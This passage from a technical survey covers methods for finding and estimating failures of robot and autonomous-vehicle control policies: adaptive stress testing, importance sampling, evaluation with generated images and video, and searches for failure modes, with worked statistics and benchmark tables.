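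The search chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a failure probability. For a later version of ACAS X, Lee and colleagues cite ordinary simulations of about 6 million encounters, in which the probability of failure was 0.017%. On a different set of 100,000 encounters it was 1.9%, more than 100 times as high. The probability depends on the distribution of encounters as well as on the software.

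The total probability of failure can be much higher than that of the most likely failing path, because many unlikely failures can add up. For example, a million failing paths with a probability of 1 in 10 billion each have a total probability of 1 in 10,000. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the likelihood of the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other single failure. This holds only if the search has found the true optimum, and they warn that it can get stuck at a local one.

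Reinforcement learning can replace the tree with a neural network that learns which disturbance to choose. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) designed one network for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing from starting distances of 26 to 44 m and at a range of speeds, so that a tester doesn't have to repeat the search for every starting condition. They replaced the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its expected value. This changes the ranking of failures. One deviation of 4 standard deviations receives the same total penalty as four deviations of 1, although under a normal distribution the four small ones are about 400 times as likely.

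The method can also compare two versions of a system by running both on the same seeds and rewarding cases in which only one fails. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. Someone testing a robot could use this to find failures that retraining introduced.

### Combining cheap and costly simulators

Adaptive stress testing needs thousands of runs, which a detailed simulator may be too slow to provide. Multi-fidelity search does most of its exploring in a simpler, faster simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first find a failure in the simpler simulator, then replay its disturbances in the detailed one. The search in the detailed simulator starts ten steps before the end of the run, when little can still change.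 Each time it finds a failure, it moves its starting point four steps back, until it covers the whole run. If it repeatedly finds no failure, the program rejects the original failure as a product of the simpler simulator's errors.

They tested the method on a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing. The table gives the number of simulation steps until the first failure in the costly simulator:

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Costly simulator alone | After cheap search | Also reusing the trained network | Cheap steps used |
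|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No tracking filter | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| No LiDAR perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | – | 100,000 |

The time saved depends on how much slower the detailed simulator is than the fast one. Without the tracking filter, the combined search needs 112,000 steps in the fast simulator to save about 42,000 in the detailed one, so it saves time only if a detailed step takes at least 2.7 times as long. Detailed simulators easily exceed that ratio. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the method found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take more than four days. Koren and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across repeated searches, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

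The method can miss failures that exist only in the high-fidelity simulator, and its developers warn against using it to estimate the total probability of failure. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, also pass results from the high-fidelity simulator back to the low-fidelity one to make it more accurate during the search. They demonstrate this in a small grid world where the low-fidelity simulator gets the effect of puddles wrong.

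### Importance sampling

To estimate the total probability $P$ of failure, a tester can draw $n$ disturbances from their ordinary distribution $p$ and count the failures. The relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}} .$$

If $P$ is 1 in 10,000, a relative error of 10% takes about a million runs, of which about 100 fail. Importance sampling draws from another distribution $q$, called the proposal, under which failures are more common, and corrects for this with a weight. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the run with disturbance $x$ fails and 0 otherwise. Then

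$$P = \int F(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[w(x)F(x)\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

The estimate is the average of $w(x_i)F(x_i)$ over the runs. It is correct on average as long as $q$ is positive wherever a failure can occur.

Suppose a sideways push on an arm follows a standard normal distribution and the arm fails if the push exceeds $c = 3.72$ standard deviations. This happens with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the tester instead draws pushes from a normal distribution centred on 3.72, half of the runs fail. The weight is $w(x) = e^{c^2/2 - cx}$, so a failure at 3.72 counts as 0.00099 of a failure and one at 4.5 as only 0.00005. The number of runs for a relative error of 10% is

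$$n = \frac{1}{0.1^2}\left(\frac{e^{c^2}\,\Phi(-2c)}{P^2} - 1\right) \approx 420,$$

where $\Phi(-2c)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $-2c$. Plain simulation needs about 2,400 times as many.

### How the estimate can go wrong

The calculation is correct only if $p$ describes the real pushes. If their standard deviation is 10% larger than in the model, the true failure probability is 3.6 in 10,000, and running more simulations makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. In the aircraft tests, the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres that caused near-collisions are even rarer than the model predicts. The error went the other way in RADIUM, whose simulator understated how often the physical car would fail.

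A tester can calibrate $p$ against accident records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a crash-rate test for self-driving cars that adjusts the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated frequency of each crash type matches the observed frequency. A tester can also use trials on the physical robot to correct a simulator's estimate statistically.

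The proposal may also miss a whole group of failures. If the arm fails under equally strong pushes from the other side, the true probability doubles to 2 in 10,000. But a proposal centred on 3.72 produces a push below −3.72 only about once in 20 trillion draws, so 420 runs give an estimate near 1 in 10,000 with a small standard error and no sign of the missing half. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes an example with three failure regions, where a thin-tailed proposal missed the third and produced a biased estimate.

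Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the damage by mixing the ordinary distribution into the proposal:

$$q(x) = \alpha\, s(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) \le W = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} .$$

Here $s$ concentrates on the suspected failures. With $N$ runs, they prove that the following bound holds with a probability of at least $1-\beta$:

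$$P \;\le\; \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2 \hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W ,$$

where $\bar Z$ and $\hat V$ are the mean and variance of the weighted outcomes. The guarantee allows for failures that the tester has not seen, and this makes it expensive. With 420 runs, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the last term alone is 4%, which is 400 times the failure probability in the example with pushes from one side. It takes about 170,000 runs to bring that term down to 1 in 10,000.

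For a braking car, Dietrich and colleagues' bound approached the true failure probability of 0.8% much faster than a bound from plain simulation. For a quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state, their bound was 1.38% after a million runs and the plain simulation bound was 1.43%, against a reference value of 1.37%. The region their program learned missed some of the quadrotor's failures, and the failure rate, at more than 1%, was high enough for plain simulation to work well.

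Importance sampling is harder in many dimensions because the weights multiply. Suppose the proposal also shifts 50 disturbances that have no influence on the failure, each by half a standard deviation. This multiplies the mean squared weight by $e^{50 \times 0.25}$, or about 270,000. The tester then needs about 140 million runs, far more than with plain simulation. A good proposal therefore has to leave irrelevant disturbances unchanged, which requires knowing what causes the failures.

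### Failure probabilities of learned policies

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to score how risky a situation is for a policy, and uses the scores to build the proposal distribution. As a safeguard, the method returns to uniform sampling when the accumulated weight becomes too small. The paper tests a learned policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, in simulation. At each step, the program could place one of 10,000 bumps or dips, up to 10 cm high or deep, near the robot.

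The estimated failure probability, from about 120,000 rollouts, was 3.58 in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures in as many rollouts, whereas the policy failed at least 681 times under the proposal distribution. The ordinary distribution gives every bump on the list the same probability, so the estimate applies to that artificial terrain. An estimate for a real building or street would require measuring how often such bumps occur there.

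The team also estimated how often a physical arm controlled by π0.5 fails to put a banana on a plate. From 50 trials, they obtained 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. An ordinary test would need about 140 trials for an interval that narrow. But a few trials carried most of the weight. The effective sample size, which shows how many equally weighted trials would be as informative in general, was

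$$\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2} = 12.44 .$$

The failure-rate estimate can be more precise than this suggests, because the trials with the largest weights are in scenes that the network predicts are safe, and successful trials add nothing to the sum. But a failure in such a scene would change the estimate sharply. If the test used the same 10% share of uniform sampling as the team's data collection, a single failure could have a weight of up to 10 and raise the estimate by 20 percentage points.

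Policies that start from random noise can also fail by chance in an unchanged scene. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this kind of risk for generative models by altering a model's weights until the rare output becomes common, then correcting for the change. The tests covered events as rare as 1 in a billion but did not include robots. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

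### Security claims and reliability claims

All these estimates need a distribution $p$, which Corso and colleagues expect to come from expert knowledge or data. An engineer can record where people leave boxes and how bright the room is, but no comparable process produces optimised patches. The engineer could calculate the chance that randomly coloured pixels form a harmful pattern, but the result would be meaningless because an attacker deliberately chooses a harmful pattern.

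What a tester can measure is the failure probability once the patch is in view, averaged over ordinary scenes. Let $P_1$ be this probability, $P_0$ the failure probability without a patch, and $a$ the share of runs in which someone has placed one. The total is

$$P = (1-a)\,P_0 + a\,P_1 .$$

If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 without a patch ($P_0$) and 99.8% with one ($P_1$), a patch in one run out of 1,000 makes failures eleven times as common. However, the share of runs with a patch, $a$, depends on who can enter the room and what they gain from a failure. It can also change suddenly if someone publishes a working pattern, so past records are a poor guide to it.

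A reliability claim is about how often failures occur without an attacker, for example that an arm fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs under the conditions of a given warehouse. Supporting it requires enough runs, sampled from a realistic distribution of those conditions. A security claim is about what an attacker could cause, for example that nobody can make the arm fail with a printed sheet smaller than 10 cm. It has to state the attacker's access and means, and the evidence for it is a thorough search for attacks within those limits.

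Improving either the accidental failure rate or resistance to attack may not improve the other. If engineers raise the arm's failure threshold from 3.72 to 4.26 standard deviations, accidental failures become ten times rarer, but an attacker who can apply a push of 5 standard deviations still succeeds every time.

Some failures can happen by accident or be caused by an attacker. Stripes can mislead a stereo camera whether they are on a fence or an attacker's poster, and coloured light can come from a shop or an attacker's spotlight. A tester can count the striped fences along a delivery route and estimate how often they will cause a wrong distance reading, but that estimate doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker needs only one place to hang a poster.

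## Testing policies on generated images and video

The searches and estimates described so far need a simulator that resembles the robot's workplace. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictive Red Teaming* that building one for a camera-based policy in a new environment can take months. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind and called RoboART, instead uses an image generator to alter photographs from the robot's normal runs. Later methods use a video model to continue the scene as the policy acts in it.

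### Predicting success from edited photographs

RoboART starts with camera images from the beginning of normal runs. The tester writes an instruction for each change they want to test, such as adding a person behind the table or turning the mat blue. The image generator Imagen 3 produces four edited versions of each image. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compares them with the original and picks the best one, or discards the original if no version follows the instruction.

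The robot does not act on the edited images. Instead, the program measures how far each one is from normal images in the policy's own features. It takes the feature vector $\phi(o)$ that the policy computes from an image $o$, finds the set $N_k(o)$ of the $k$ most similar normal training images, and averages the distances:

$$s(o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(o)} \left(1 - \cos\left(\phi(o), \phi(o_i)\right)\right).$$

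An image counts as an anomaly if $s(o)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To set the threshold, the tester needs the policy's success rate $R$ in normal conditions and the scores of $n$ further normal images. Conformal prediction, which sets thresholds with a guaranteed rate of false alarms, puts $\tau$ at the $\lceil (n+1)R \rceil$-th smallest of these scores. With a success rate of 65% and 70 images, this is the 47th smallest, so about a third of normal images count as anomalies, close to the 35% of runs that fail. The predicted success rate after a change is the share of edited images whose scores do not exceed $\tau$. If 90 of 100 edited images exceed it, the prediction is 10%.

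The guarantee covers only how often new normal images exceed the threshold. It does not imply that the policy fails on unusual images, since a policy may still grasp an object in front of an unfamiliar wall. Only trials on a robot can show whether the anomaly rate predicts failures.

### Twelve changes on a physical arm

Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations of grasping. One was a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise as flow-matching policies do. The other was a hybrid that also used a motion planner to approach the object. Each succeeded in about 65% of normal trials. The twelve changes were three colours of light, three colours of mat, two trash cans, a laptop, a candle, a person close to the table, and a different table height. The team ran at least 20 trials of each change with each policy, for a total of more than 500 hardware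 trials.

Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, even though the demonstrations included objects in many positions. A person nearby made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter far more than the person.

On average, the predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by 0.10 for the hybrid policy and 0.19 for the diffusion policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlations were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. With 20 trials per condition, perfect predictions would differ from the measured rates by at most about 0.09 on average. The hybrid policy's error is close to that limit, but the diffusion policy's is about twice as large. Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly the noise to expect from 20 trials, which overstates the noise.

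Both errors are the lowest the team found when varying $k$ and the number of normal images used for comparison. Across all settings, the errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 for the hybrid policy and from 0.19 to 0.25 for the diffusion policy. A tester without hardware results would not know which setting to choose.

More realistic edits might not help much. When the team used about 20 real photographs of each changed scene instead of 100 edited ones, the errors were 0.20 and 0.21, although using fewer images adds noise. They also had to adjust the threshold by hand for the diffusion policy, because the standard rule flagged most images in the changed scenes.

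Some edits only approximate the real change. To imitate a different table height, the program recoloured the mat and zoomed in on the table, so the prediction may partly reflect the new colour. Lighting edits left the shadows unchanged. RoboART also uses only the first image of each run and cannot detect changes that don't affect the image, such as a heavier object. Its ranking is still useful for deciding which conditions to test first or where to collect more demonstrations.

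### Letting a video model continue the scene

A video model can simulate what happens after the arm moves, which an edited photograph cannot. It generates the next frames from the current images and the robot's planned poses, and the policy uses these frames to choose its next movements, so the test is closed-loop. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes such a system. Its developers fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings and had it generate four camera views together as tiles of one frame.

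One study compared eight versions of a vision-language-action model on five tasks for a two-armed robot. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it succeeded. The study checked the results of this and later tests against more than 1,600 trials on physical robots. The ranking from the generated runs was accurate, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Correlation does not reveal such an offset, since predictions of 20%, 40% and 60% correlate perfectly with real rates of 50%, 70% and 90%. The system is therefore better suited to comparing policies than to estimating how often a policy will fail.

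For unfamiliar scenes, an image editor changed the overhead view and a version of Veo generated the other three camera views. The team then rebuilt the scenes physically. Extra toys on the table lowered the strongest policy's success rate the least, a coloured cloth lowered it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up lowered it the most. This order matched the prediction from the generated runs. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86 across four kinds of change (the team counted small and large toys separately). With so few points, unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least this high about 7% of the time.

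The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot instead reached for a banana, which was more familiar.

### Unsafe scenes rebuilt with props

The team also used the video model for tests that could injure someone or damage equipment. They generated pairs of a scene and an instruction and screened them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each pair had to contain a hazard that was apparent only from the image and the instruction together. It also had to either leave a choice open, such as which of several bottles to pick up, where to put it, or how to hold a knife, or place a person where a wrong movement could hurt them. The team was not interested in openly dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter can reject them without running the policy.

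In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe way, so the method can find real hazards. The team does not report how many scenes they generated or how many predicted behaviours did not recur on the physical robot, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

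### Whether policies fail in the same way

Reported agreement with physical robots is even closer for newer video models. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. A correlation across tasks can be high merely because the model distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) says that agreement also depends on the policies tested, since a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations.

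Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, therefore compared how policies fail, not just how often. They ran five policies in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot, and in seven video models. They also repeated the RoboTwin runs to see how much the results vary by chance. For part of the test, they chose 60 pairs of similar scenes between which the success rate in RoboTwin differed by at least 30 percentage points:

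| Agreement with the first RoboTwin runs | RoboTwin repeated | Best video model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates, correlation across policies | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Stage at which policies fail, correlation across policies | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Harder scene identified, object moved | 100% | 68.5% |
| Harder scene identified, object rotated | 95% | 59.0% |
| Harder scene identified, object resized | 100% | 75.8% |

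The best model differs from row to row. The model with the highest correlation for success rates had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stage of failure, so it was somewhat useful for comparing policies but not for locating their weaknesses.

Each of the 420 comparisons tested one video model on one pair of scenes, and in 400 of them the model understated the change in the policy's success rate. Zhang and colleagues measured the RoboTwin rates again with fresh random seeds, so a lucky choice of pairs does not explain the gap. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four video models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. An environment search looks for such drops, so a video model that understates them can make a fragile policy look robust.

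Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 324,000 generated video segments in *GigaWorld-1*. The segments were joined into full runs, which people then scored. Models entered in a public contest often overestimated how well policies would do. The team's own model came closer to the real success rates, but the team still lists excessive optimism about failed contacts as an open problem. The Veo system underestimated how well policies would do, so a tester has to measure each generator's bias before correcting for it.

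Ma and colleagues also found that standard measures of video quality can be misleading. Models that generated videos with more stable backgrounds tended to be worse at evaluating policies (correlation −0.45), because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. Visual fidelity had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores, partly because those scores also reward fidelity.

### Invented contacts and contradictory views

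A video model generates likely frames, whereas a physics engine computes whether the gripper touches a cup. In many training videos a cup rises after a gripper closes, so the model may show the cup rising even if the gripper missed it. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) gives an automatic judge a list of typical errors: the object jumps to its goal, vanishes and reappears there, or moves without the robot causing it. A judge that looks only at the last frame would count all of these as successes. In one of the Veo videos, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

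The training data help explain the bias towards success. Demonstrations usually show one action from each starting situation, so a model can reproduce them without learning what a different action would have caused. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful movements, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and executed the altered versions to see which failed. They then rated the movements with Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a score for the outcome. On LIBERO's Goal suite, it gave 79% of the failing movements a score above 0.5 and distinguished failures from successes no better than chance.

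Training on the verified failures and successes reduced that share to 30%, but the share of successful movements that the model wrongly rated as failures rose from 30.5% to 38.0%. On the Long suite, the model rated about 99% of successful movements as failures both before and after this training, so a low rate of false successes does not by itself show that a model is a good evaluator. A video model for a physical arm, trained only on successful demonstrations, predicted success-like outcomes for 27 of 30 failing movements. Two versions that also learned from verified failures did so for 10 and 12 of the 30.

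Small errors also grow over time, because the model generates each new segment from its own earlier frames. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the generated robot grasps an object and the real one misses it. Starting the video shortly before the critical moment leaves less time for errors to build up. Ma and colleagues measured the drift over 40 seconds and found that the squared pixel error of one general-purpose video model grew about fivefold. Giving another model a memory of the first frame and of earlier segments made its videos much more accurate throughout.

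Generated camera views can also contradict each other. RoboART edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added trash can may have a different shape in each. A policy that combines both views may then fail because of a contradiction that no real scene contains. Generating all views together, as the Veo system does, reduces the problem, but its developers list keeping views consistent for a minute or more as future work.

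### Searching inside a generator

In the tests with RoboART and Veo, people chose the kinds of change to make to the scenes. An automatic search could try far more scenes, but it would also select for scenes where the generator is wrong. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 1,000 scenes, and the generator shows 6 of these failures but also shows false failures in 5% of the other scenes. The search reports about 56 failing scenes, only 6 of them real, and misses the other 4 real failures.

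Researchers have measured a similar effect in planning, where a program searches for actions instead of scenes. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, used the cross-entropy method to find actions that a learned model predicted would lead through a door to a goal. When they executed the best plan after each round, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The longer search had found actions whose outcome the model mispredicted. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, compared with at most 8% in the other six.

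*DexWAC* (2026), a study of robot hands, reports that exploitation of errors in learned simulators is especially pronounced when a program picks the best of many proposed actions. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing these simulators under heavy optimisation because ordinary validation can miss such errors.

The model's predictions are little help in recognising plans that will fail. In the door task, the predicted distance to the goal was about as small for plans that failed as for plans that worked. Tian and colleagues instead trained a small network to infer the robot's movement from the predicted states, and penalised plans that did not match the inferred movement. This raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

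A tester could apply the same idea to generated video and reject runs in which the arm does not follow its commands. This check would not catch a cup that moves by itself, so the reported failures still need a trial on the robot, with props where necessary. The tester should also try some scenes that the generator rated safe, because trials of the reported failures alone cannot reveal failures that the generator missed.

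## From failed runs to failure modes

A failure mode is a recurring way of failing with a common cause. Suppose a search returns 200 runs in which a robot arm fails to pick up a cup, and the lamp was low in 190 of them. Those 190 runs may all reflect the same weakness, but the low lamp didn't necessarily cause the failures, because the search may also have moved the cup or the camera. To find a failure mode, a tester needs varied failures and then experiments that isolate the cause.

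### Keeping the worst scene of each kind

Quality-diversity search looks for many different failures instead of a single worst one. The tester chooses a few properties that describe a scene and divides their ranges into cells. The program stores the worst scene found so far in each cell and creates new candidates by slightly changing stored scenes. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described the basic method in 2015.

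Suppose the properties are lamp height (low or high) and the cup's side of the table (left or right). With a low lamp and the cup on the left, the policy fails in 90% of runs in one scene and 95% in another. With a high lamp and the cup on the right, it fails in 40%. A search that reports its two worst scenes returns two versions of the same problem. The archive keeps the 95% scene and the 40% scene, and the search can next try the two combinations whose cells are still empty.

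Zhao and colleagues' version of this search, Q-DEG, varies 25 parameters. A grid over these would have about 34 million cells even with two values for each, so Q-DEG instead groups scenes by how the policy represents them. It records the activity of the last hidden layer before the action output at the start of each rollout, averages this over four rollouts, and compresses the average to two numbers, which place the scene in one cell of a 100 × 100 grid.

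CMA-ES proposes the scenes. Its feedback is the estimated failure rate $\hat P$ minus a threshold $t$ that belongs to the scene's cell. After each scene, the threshold rises:

$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha \max(\hat P, t), \qquad \alpha = 0.1 .$$

If ten scenes with a failure rate of 0.75 have landed in one cell, the cell's threshold is 0.49, so another such scene scores only 0.26. A scene with a failure rate of 0.5 in an empty cell scores 0.5, so the search moves towards the new kind of scene. When no new scene scores above zero, the program restarts from the worst scene in an occupied cell. Scenes in which all four rollouts fail still count as zero, so the worst scene a cell can hold is one that the policy solved once in four attempts.

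Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random sampling near the normal scene and with CMA-ES rewarded only for failures. Each method had 3,200 rollouts. Q-DEG found about as many partly failing scenes as CMA-ES for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, and more for π0.5. For all three policies, its scenes also looked more varied to a general-purpose image network. The team then ran the unchanged policies again on some of the scenes. The success rates were:

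| Scenes found by | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 29.2% | 56.3% | 77.4% |
| CMA-ES | 27.9% | 45.8% | 55.0% |
| Q-DEG | 54.8% | 47.2% | 38.0% |

Q-DEG found the hardest scenes for π0.5, the most robust of the three policies, but its more varied scenes were much easier for π0-FAST than those from the other two methods.

The 3,200 rollouts also cover only 800 scenes, so at least 92% of the archive's 10,000 cells stay empty and few scenes compete for the same one. The two numbers capture only about half of the variation in the policy's features and, like the measure of visual variety, describe only the start of the run. Two scenes can look different at the start and both end with the gripper closing too early. Sorting the archive by how the run ended, for example by the stage reached and the gripper's final position, would bring it closer to a list of failure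 modes.

### Learning where a policy fails

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, train a classifier on the results so far and use it to choose the next scene. Each scene contains one of seven objects, and the search sets its position and orientation. The simulated robot has to pick it up. At each step, the program draws a set of candidate scenes. At first it runs the candidate farthest from all earlier scenes. Once it has seen both a success and a failure, it trains a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the failure probability $p$. In one version, test number $i$ of $N$ is the candidate with the highest

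$$\alpha\, p + (1-\alpha)\, d, \qquad \alpha = \min(0.85,\; i/N),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest earlier scene, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose one candidate has $p = 0.9$ and $d = 0.2$, and another has $p = 0.3$ and $d = 0.8$. At test 50 of 200, their scores are 0.38 and 0.68, so the program explores the unfamiliar scene. At test 150, they are 0.73 and 0.43, so it runs the likely failure. Another version sorts the candidates by distance and runs the first one that the classifier expects to fail.

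The baselines were random scenes and scenes chosen only for their distance from earlier ones. Each search had 200 tests, and the team repeated it ten times. The guided columns give the best version for each measure:

| Policy | Failures, random | Failures, distance only | Failures, guided | Area covered by failing runs, random | Area covered, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
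| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 63.2% | 70.1% |

GR00T-N1.6 failed more often because the program chose harder scenes, so these percentages reflect the choice of tests rather than the quality of the policies. Spreading the scenes out found only slightly more failures than random sampling, so the gain comes from the classifier.

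The guided search mostly found more of the same kinds of failure that random testing found. For GR00T-N1.6, it raised the number of failures per search from about 71 to 131, but the share of the table that the failing runs covered rose by only five percentage points. The number of objects with at least one failure could hardly rise, since random testing already found failures with nearly all seven. A single pick-up task also leaves little room for different ways of failing.

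### Moving one object and nothing else

Both searches change several things at once. To identify a cause, a tester changes one factor and keeps the instruction, the other objects, the robot's starting pose and the camera the same.

An, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied this to an object irrelevant to the task. They moved it around the table and recorded how often the policy failed. To build a reference map, they divided the table into a 14 × 14 grid and ran about 50 rollouts per cell. Averaged over all positions, the failure rate was between 15% and 58% for five policies on LIBERO and a second benchmark, VLA-Arena. For π0.5 on LIBERO, it was 31%.

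The failures clustered in certain areas, which the team calls positional blind spots. They measured the clustering with Moran's $I$, which is near 1 if neighbouring cells have similar values and near 0 if high and low values are scattered. Moran's $I$ was 0.86 for π0.5 on LIBERO.

Since only the object's position changes, the position must cause the differences between cells. The maps do not show why, but the object might block the arm, hide the target from a camera or attract the gripper. Blocking is probably not the whole explanation, because policies trained on the same demonstrations should follow similar paths, yet their blind spots were in different places. An and colleagues also compare positions only with each other, so the 31% failure rate does not show how much worse the policies perform with the object than without it.

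For a cheaper search, they used 7 × 7 cells with 20 rollouts each. They ranked the cells by a log-likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the results. One is that the cell has its own failure rate, and the other is that the whole table shares one rate:

$$\text{LLR} = \ln \frac{p_{1}^{c_1}(1-p_1)^{n_1-c_1}\; p_{2}^{c_2}(1-p_2)^{n_2-c_2}}{p^{c}(1-p)^{n-c}} .$$

Here $c_1$ of $n_1$ rollouts fail in the cell and $c_2$ of $n_2$ fail elsewhere, $c$ and $n$ are the totals, and each $p$ is the corresponding failure rate. If 12 of 20 rollouts fail in one cell and 288 of 960 fail elsewhere, the log-likelihood ratio is 3.75. This means the results are about 43 times as probable with a separate failure rate for that cell as with one rate for all cells. This is weaker evidence than it seems because there are 49 cells. Even if the true rate were 30% in every cell, about one search in five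 would contain a cell with 12 or more failures.

The program always reports the seven highest-ranked cells, regardless of how strong the evidence is. For UniVLA, a policy that learned partly from videos without robot actions, only two of the seven matched the reference map. Averaged over the policies, 64% of the reported cells were correct, and the search found 82% of the blind-spot area.

An adaptive search with the same number of rollouts did worse. It ran five rollouts per cell and spent the rest on the ten worst cells, and 46% of its reported cells were correct. Five rollouts are too few to identify the worst cells reliably. If the true failure rate is 30% everywhere, about eight of the 49 cells will have three or more failures by chance. Adaptive testing worked well in *FATE-VLA* because the goal was to collect failures, but a map also requires reliable results from the safe cells.

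### Seven factors in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends controlled comparison to seven factors. It contains 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. The overview camera may move up to twice as far away, turn by 2 to 10 degrees or swing up to 75 degrees around the scene. Other versions change the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the light, the textures of the table and room, or the image quality. Layout changes add objects or move the target. Policies train only on the original demonstrations.

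The results for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 come from Fei and colleagues. The newer results come from *ΔWAM* (2026), a study of world action models. All figures are success rates in percent:

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | X-VLA | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 13.8 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
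| Robot start | 3.5 | 31.9 | 6.0 | 89.7 | 44.5 | 63.3 | 77.5 |
| Language | 23.0 | 79.5 | 58.8 | 75.7 | 68.9 | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| Light | 8.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 88.2 | 78.2 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 96.0 | 53.7 | 88.9 | 94.6 |
| Noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 62.7 | 37.7 | 92.7 | 89.7 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 60.7 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| All changes | 15.6 | 69.6 | 53.6 | 71.4 | 51.5 | 82.2 | 85.7 |

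Among more recent models, *E0.5* (2026), which builds on a network for reconstructing 3D scenes, reports 88.8% overall. Its lowest results are 83.7% for changes to how the robot starts and 84.4% for changes to the camera. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a version of ABot-M0, another recent model.

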